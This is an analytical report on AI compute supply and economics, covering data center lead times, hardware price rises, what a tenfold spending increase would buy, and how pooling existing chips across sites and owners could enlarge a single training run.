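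Hyperion's lead time also depends on which milestone is counted. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of four to five years was for completing the whole site. Its estimate for the first phase is January 2028, about three years after its records of the site begin. The shorter figure is a better measure of how soon money becomes computing power, because a developer can train models on the first phase while builders work on the next.

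The clearest recent delay was at Microsoft, which cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside computing capacity was arriving late. Some of that capacity will now arrive in the first half of 2027, according to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026). Microsoft still expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last three months of 2026, up from the previous quarter, according to Herrera's *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (2026).

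IREN, a company that rents out AI servers, postponed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or possibly late February. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN blamed its suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it didn't name. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked IREN for better networking equipment, which delayed some capacity until January or February.

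This is a mild case. The cut was 3% of the year's budget, and IREN's delay was a month or two, part of which Microsoft may have caused by changing the design. Microsoft also added capacity quickly that year, including a gigawatt in the spring quarter. But the episode shows that renting capacity no longer guarantees quick delivery, even for one of the world's richest buyers.

### When extra money raises prices

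Total spending equals the number of machines sold times their average price. If suppliers cannot make more machines, higher spending can only raise the price. If they can make 30% more and buyers double their spending, the average price rises by 54%.

Something like this has happened in 2026. In October, TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in cloud companies' capital expenditure from 50% to 60%, which adds almost $100 billion. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce linked the increase to more expensive servers, rising component costs and the advance payments that some suppliers now demand. None of these puts more machines into data centers in 2027. In the same forecast, TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow much faster than shipments, though each new server is more powerful.

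TrendForce points mainly to memory, which had already become the largest cost in an AI chip. The four largest chip designers spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory made up about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. Part of that $20 billion came from more memory per chip rather than higher prices, since Nvidia's B300 carries twice as much as its H200.

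Other suppliers are raising their prices too. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* says TSMC may charge up to 20% more for advanced packaging, though TSMC has not confirmed this. 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长* reports that Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to add to its spending in the first half of 2027.

Nvidia's accounts help to separate higher prices from higher output. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Its production costs almost doubled too, from about $15 billion to $29 billion, so its gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, rose only from 73.4% to 74.8%. If Nvidia had doubled its prices and sold the same products at the same cost, the margin would have risen to about 87%.

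Nvidia's growth therefore came mostly from selling more or costlier hardware, not from a higher markup. The figures don't show how much of the extra cost was for additional chips and how much was for more expensive memory. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A fall could mean suppliers are taking a larger share of what customers pay, but margins also tend to dip when a company starts selling a new product, as Nvidia is doing with its Vera Rubin systems.

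Nvidia has also reserved a great deal of future production. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. At its current rate of spending on production, these commitments would last more than three years, though growth will use them up sooner. A rival that suddenly raised its budget would find that Nvidia had already reserved much of the capacity it wanted.

Fixed supply limits the industry as a whole much more than it limits one buyer. Suppose all buyers together spend $720 billion a year on AI hardware, and one of them raises its budget from $30 billion to $300 billion. Total spending rises to $990 billion, and if output stays the same, prices rise by about 38%. That buyer now gets 30% of the hardware instead of 4%, about seven times as much as before, while everyone else gets 27% less. Existing contracts would slow this down, but a single lab or government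 can still turn money into compute much faster than the whole industry can.

### What a tenfold budget would buy after 6, 18 and 48 months

Now suppose that all buyers together raise their spending tenfold in December 2026, from almost $1 trillion a year to almost $10 trillion, and keep it there. Private finance could not supply such a sum, so the example only tests what suppliers could do with it. It uses TSMC's packaging capacity as a measure of AI chip production and relies on these assumptions:

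- Without the extra money, capacity grows from 130,000 wafers a month to 200,000 at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, then by 30% a year.
- The extra money adds nothing to production in the first six months. It raises production to 50% above the planned level after 18 months and to twice that level after 48 months.
- Companies start with as many chips as suppliers would make in 15 months at the current rate, and they retire none.
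- Chips do not improve. In reality they will, but they would do so without the extra money too.

Every figure in the table is a multiple of its level in December 2026.

| | 6 months | 18 months | 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned chip production | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Chip production with ten times the money | 1.3 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| Average price, if buyers spend the whole budget | 7.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
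| Compute stock as planned | 1.5 | 2.7 | 7.8 |
| Compute stock with ten times the money | 1.5 | 3.0 | 12.4 |

After six months, the extra trillions have added almost no computing power. Most of the chips that arrive by June 2027 come from wafers that TSMC started before the budget rose or soon afterward, in factories that were already full. Buyers would probably not pay eight times the old price for these chips. They would spend much of the money on deposits for later years, which would count as AI spending but not add any compute yet.

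After 18 months, packaging equipment ordered at the start is running, and memory and processor factories have switched some of their lines from phones and PCs to AI. They have room to do this because AI was expected to use only about 20% of the world's memory wafers in 2026. Production is 50% above plan, but the stock of compute is only 13% larger than it would have been, because most of the additional chips have arrived in the last few months.

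After 48 months, the first new chip factories are open and the stock is about 60% larger than planned. If the extra money had no effect on production at 18 months either, and production doubled only at the end, the stock would still be about 40% larger. The estimate for 48 months is more likely to be too high than too low, because production at that level would strain other supplies.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a data center at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. If three-quarters of this year's $957 billion is for AI, that share pays for about 16 gigawatts, and 6.8 times as much spending would pay for about 110 gigawatts a year. According to the notes on Patel's interview, 3.5 of ASML's most advanced machines can support a gigawatt of AI chips, and there will be about 700 such machines by 2030. AI would then need more than half of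 them, leaving the rest to make chips for every phone, PC and ordinary server. The electricity would be even harder to find. By the figures in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the industry would have to add more than three times Britain's generating capacity in a single year.

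## Putting existing computers together for one training run

A developer that wants a much larger training run next year can get it fastest by pooling chips that now belong to many owners or serve many uses. These chips already exist and have power, so nobody has to build a factory or a data center first. The possible gain is large because final training runs use only a small part of the world's AI chips.

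### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, the world had 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). At that rate, 31 to 42 million should be running by the end of 2026, and the calculations below use 36 million. About three-fifths of them would be less than a year old. The compute sold each quarter has grown at a similar pace, about 2.5-fold a year (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*).

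Ownership has become more concentrated. The five largest hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google owned about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

Owners use only some of their chips to develop frontier models. Google says about half of its machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with other uses, such as recommending content. Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five best-equipped labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and xAI) together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% to 51% of those in operation.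 Smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, and people working on images, biology or robotics used much of the rest.

AI labs use their chips either to serve customers or to do research, and OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Most research compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the lab never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much goes to the final runs of released models at three companies.

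| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the operations needed to train each released model and priced them at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The share of MiniMax's research spending that went to training released models depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls to about 12%. All three percentages understate final runs' share of operations, because final runs use their chips more fully than experiments do.

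Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend more of their research compute on final runs, because they can copy methods that leaders have already tested. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to tell whether they were right.

If OpenAI's 2024 share also held in 2025, final runs took about 5% of its compute, other research took 45% and serving customers took 50%. Anthropic's accounts are less detailed. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training, but the training figure probably includes experiments.

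Individual runs also seem to use only a small part of Anthropic's fleet. Kaplan's figure of 1e26 FLOP for most of the 2026 Claude models is an upper limit, and many took considerably less. According to backslashN's discussion thread, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives a score. A 100-day run of that size would occupy about 2.5% of the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Nesov guesses in the thread that the larger Claude Fable 5.0 might have needed 3e26 FLOP, which would occupy about 7% of that fleet over the same 100 days.

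### How much larger a run could become

OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thought in May that its fleet would roughly quadruple again in 2026, which would bring it to about 7 million. OpenAI's spending growth supports this estimate. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that growth at threefold a year, and three times the money buys nearly four times the compute if each dollar buys 30% more. Higher rental prices in 2026 may have reduced that gain. Anthropic is catching up, with nearly $10 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

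The table shows how much computation each pool of chips could do in 100 days with 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization. It assumes that OpenAI still uses half its chips for research.

| Chips in the run | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Multiple of a 1e26 run | Multiple of Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research chips | 3.5 million | 1.2e28 | 120 | 30 |
| OpenAI's whole fleet | 7 million | 2.4e28 | 240 | 60 |
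| All AI chips in the United States | 26 million | 9e28 | 900 | 225 |
| All AI chips in the world | 36 million | 1.2e29 | 1,200 | 300 |

With 8-bit arithmetic, every run would be twice as large. The multiples would be much smaller if a developer has already done a larger run than is publicly known. Two months of training on OpenAI's whole Abilene site would use about 2e27 FLOP. A run on OpenAI's fleet would be 12 times as large as that, one on the country's computers 45 times, and one on the world's computers 60 times.

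Berg and Ho get a much smaller factor, four to five, for consolidating American compute because they compare the whole country with its largest project and assume that the training run keeps the same share of the project's chips. The figures above give a similar ratio. All the chips in the United States came to about six times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, and should come to a little under four times at the end of 2026.

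Most of the 900-fold increase therefore comes from a single company's computers. OpenAI could make a 1e26 run 240 times larger without using any competitor's chips. Taking over every other AI chip in the country would multiply that by less than four. Going from the country to the world would add only 40%, and rival governments would have to cooperate. China's contribution would be modest. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents.

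### Training across several sites

No single data center can hold 7 million H100-equivalents today, so a run of that size would have to connect several. The usual method is to give each site a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After every step, the sites exchange their corrections, average them and update their copies.

Suppose the model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correction to each parameter takes two bytes, and a step lasts 20 seconds. Each site must then send about 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, per step. Counterpoint Research describes a Broadcom router chip, the Jericho 4, that handles 51.2 terabits per second and can serve clusters of more than 200,000 machines in several data centers. At that speed, the exchange takes about 0.3 seconds. A link of 1 terabit per second would take 16 seconds, nearly doubling the length of each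 step. An ordinary internet connection of 1 gigabit per second would take more than four hours.

Distance matters little for this method, because light crosses 1,000 kilometers of fiber in about 5 milliseconds. But developers can't easily split a single layer of the model between distant sites, because the pieces would have to exchange results many times within each step.

Companies have already trained frontier models across more than one site. Google used several data centers for Gemini Ultra in 2023, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. In November 2025, Microsoft described a dedicated fiber network that would let its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, work on one training job. These projects show that a company can join a few of its own sites, but not that dozens of sites with different owners could work together.

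Developers can also make the sites communicate less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes. In small experiments, DiLoCo with eight groups of machines performed as well as ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. The start-up Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents. That run took about 6e22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 1e26, so it is weak evidence about a national run.

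Adding sites also increases the amount of text processed in each training step. Beyond a certain amount, more text per step barely improves the correction made to the model, so the extra chips are mostly wasted. Developers can use those chips to train a bigger model instead, but that changes what they need to know before they start.

### Chips, failures and contracts

The chips in a national pool would come from several designers. Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon relies heavily on its own Trainium chips. Epoch AI notes that converting these chips to H100-equivalents ignores differences in memory and software, but considers the conversion most accurate for training.

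Mixing different kinds of chips can waste most of the gain from combining sites. If one site works twice as fast as another and both receive equal shares of each step, the fast site spends half its time waiting. Together they finish no sooner than the fast site would alone. Engineers can avoid this by giving the fast site two-thirds of the work. But they still have to write and test the training software for each kind of chip, and small differences in how chips round numbers can be hard to trace.

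Larger runs are also interrupted more often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, yet it kept useful training going more than 90% of the time. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on a million chips would be interrupted every three minutes. The American pool might contain 10 million physical chips, since many are faster than an H100, and a run on all of them would be interrupted every 18 seconds. Engineers could not stop the whole run each time, so they would need software that lets one group of machines drop out and rejoin while the others continue.

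Taking chips from customers costs revenue. OpenAI earns about $50 billion a year, so closing its services for 100 days would cost it almost $14 billion and give many users a reason to switch to a competitor. In return, its largest possible training run would only double, from 1.2e28 to 2.4e28 FLOP. The half of its chips used for research is cheaper to take than the half that serves customers. Growing demand makes the customer half even more expensive to take. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that users' demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

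Contracts protect many of these customers. The cloud company that supplies a lab may itself rent the chips from someone else, as Microsoft does from smaller clouds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that outside investors own part of some data centers and that some chips serve as collateral for loans. So a private buyer might need several companies to agree before it could use one building. Money can solve this when an owner wants to sell access, as xAI did when it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. A government could use its priority powers to move ahead of other customers, but only within its own country.

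Competitors would also have to trust one another, because the usual method puts a complete copy of the model at every site. Each additional partner is another place from which someone could steal it.

### Whether the larger run would be worth it

A much larger run needs much more data. Training compute is about six times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token). Nesov's current guess for Claude Opus 4 models is 60 tokens per active parameter. If that ratio stays fixed, a run of 1e26 FLOP needs about 32 trillion tokens, a run on OpenAI's whole fleet could use 490 trillion, and a run on all the chips in the United States could use 950 trillion.

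In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens. At Nesov's ratio, that is enough for a run of 9e27 FLOP, which would take 2.6 million H100-equivalents 100 days. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for simpler models, the text would be enough for up to 2.7e28 FLOP, slightly more than OpenAI's whole fleet could do. OpenAI would therefore run short of new text before it needed anyone else's chips at Nesov's ratio, or soon after it began to add them at 20 tokens per parameter. It could repeat text, have models write more of it or train on video, but each substitute would need testing at a smaller scale.

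Engineers would want trial runs, and Berg and Ho suggest that the need for them may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and required more human effort than expected. Going from 1e26 to 9e28 FLOP is almost three tenfold increases. With all the chips in the United States, a trial of 1e28 FLOP would take only 11 days, but engineers would then have to study the results and fix problems.

The finished model would also be expensive to use. At Nesov's ratio, a run of 9e28 FLOP produces a model with about 16 trillion active parameters, 30 times as many as a run of 1e26 FLOP, so generating each word would take about 30 times as much computing. Its owner would probably save it for important work at first, or use its answers to train smaller models.

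Experiments are the main alternative use for the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress depends on research labor and research compute:

**software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

If a lab quadruples its research compute and keeps its labor the same, its algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast. Suppose they normally improve 3.5-fold a year, or 1.4-fold in 100 days. With four times the compute, they would improve 1.9-fold in the same 100 days. The lab could apply the extra gain, a factor of about 1.35, to every later model.

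This looks small beside a run that is hundreds of times larger. By the same arithmetic, a lab that stopped all experiments for 100 days would forgo a 1.4-fold improvement in its algorithms but could put about ten times as much compute into final runs. Yet OpenAI used only a tenth of its research compute for final runs in 2024. Labs evidently expect less from larger runs than the multiple suggests, plausibly because data is limited and large models are costly to serve. They also need experiments to find out how to train the next model at all. AI tools that add research labor make experiments more valuable by giving the lab more ideas to test. The research group METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the growth in research compute.

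Reinforcement learning would suit a pool of distant machines better than ordinary training does. Most of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, and the sites only need to exchange finished attempts and occasional updates. Reinforcement learning also needs less new human-written text. But developers need tasks whose answers they can check, and more chips allow more attempts at once but don't make a long attempt finish sooner. Chips also run less efficiently when a model is generating text, so the run would perform fewer operations than the table indicates.

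Developers may also decide against a run they could carry out. Nesov notes that Anthropic delayed a large training run until January 2027 as one of its voluntary steps to slow the frontier, and guesses the run will use 1.5e27 FLOP. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that labs adopt common limits on model capabilities and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough. A pooled run hundreds of times larger than today's could pass several of those limits at once.
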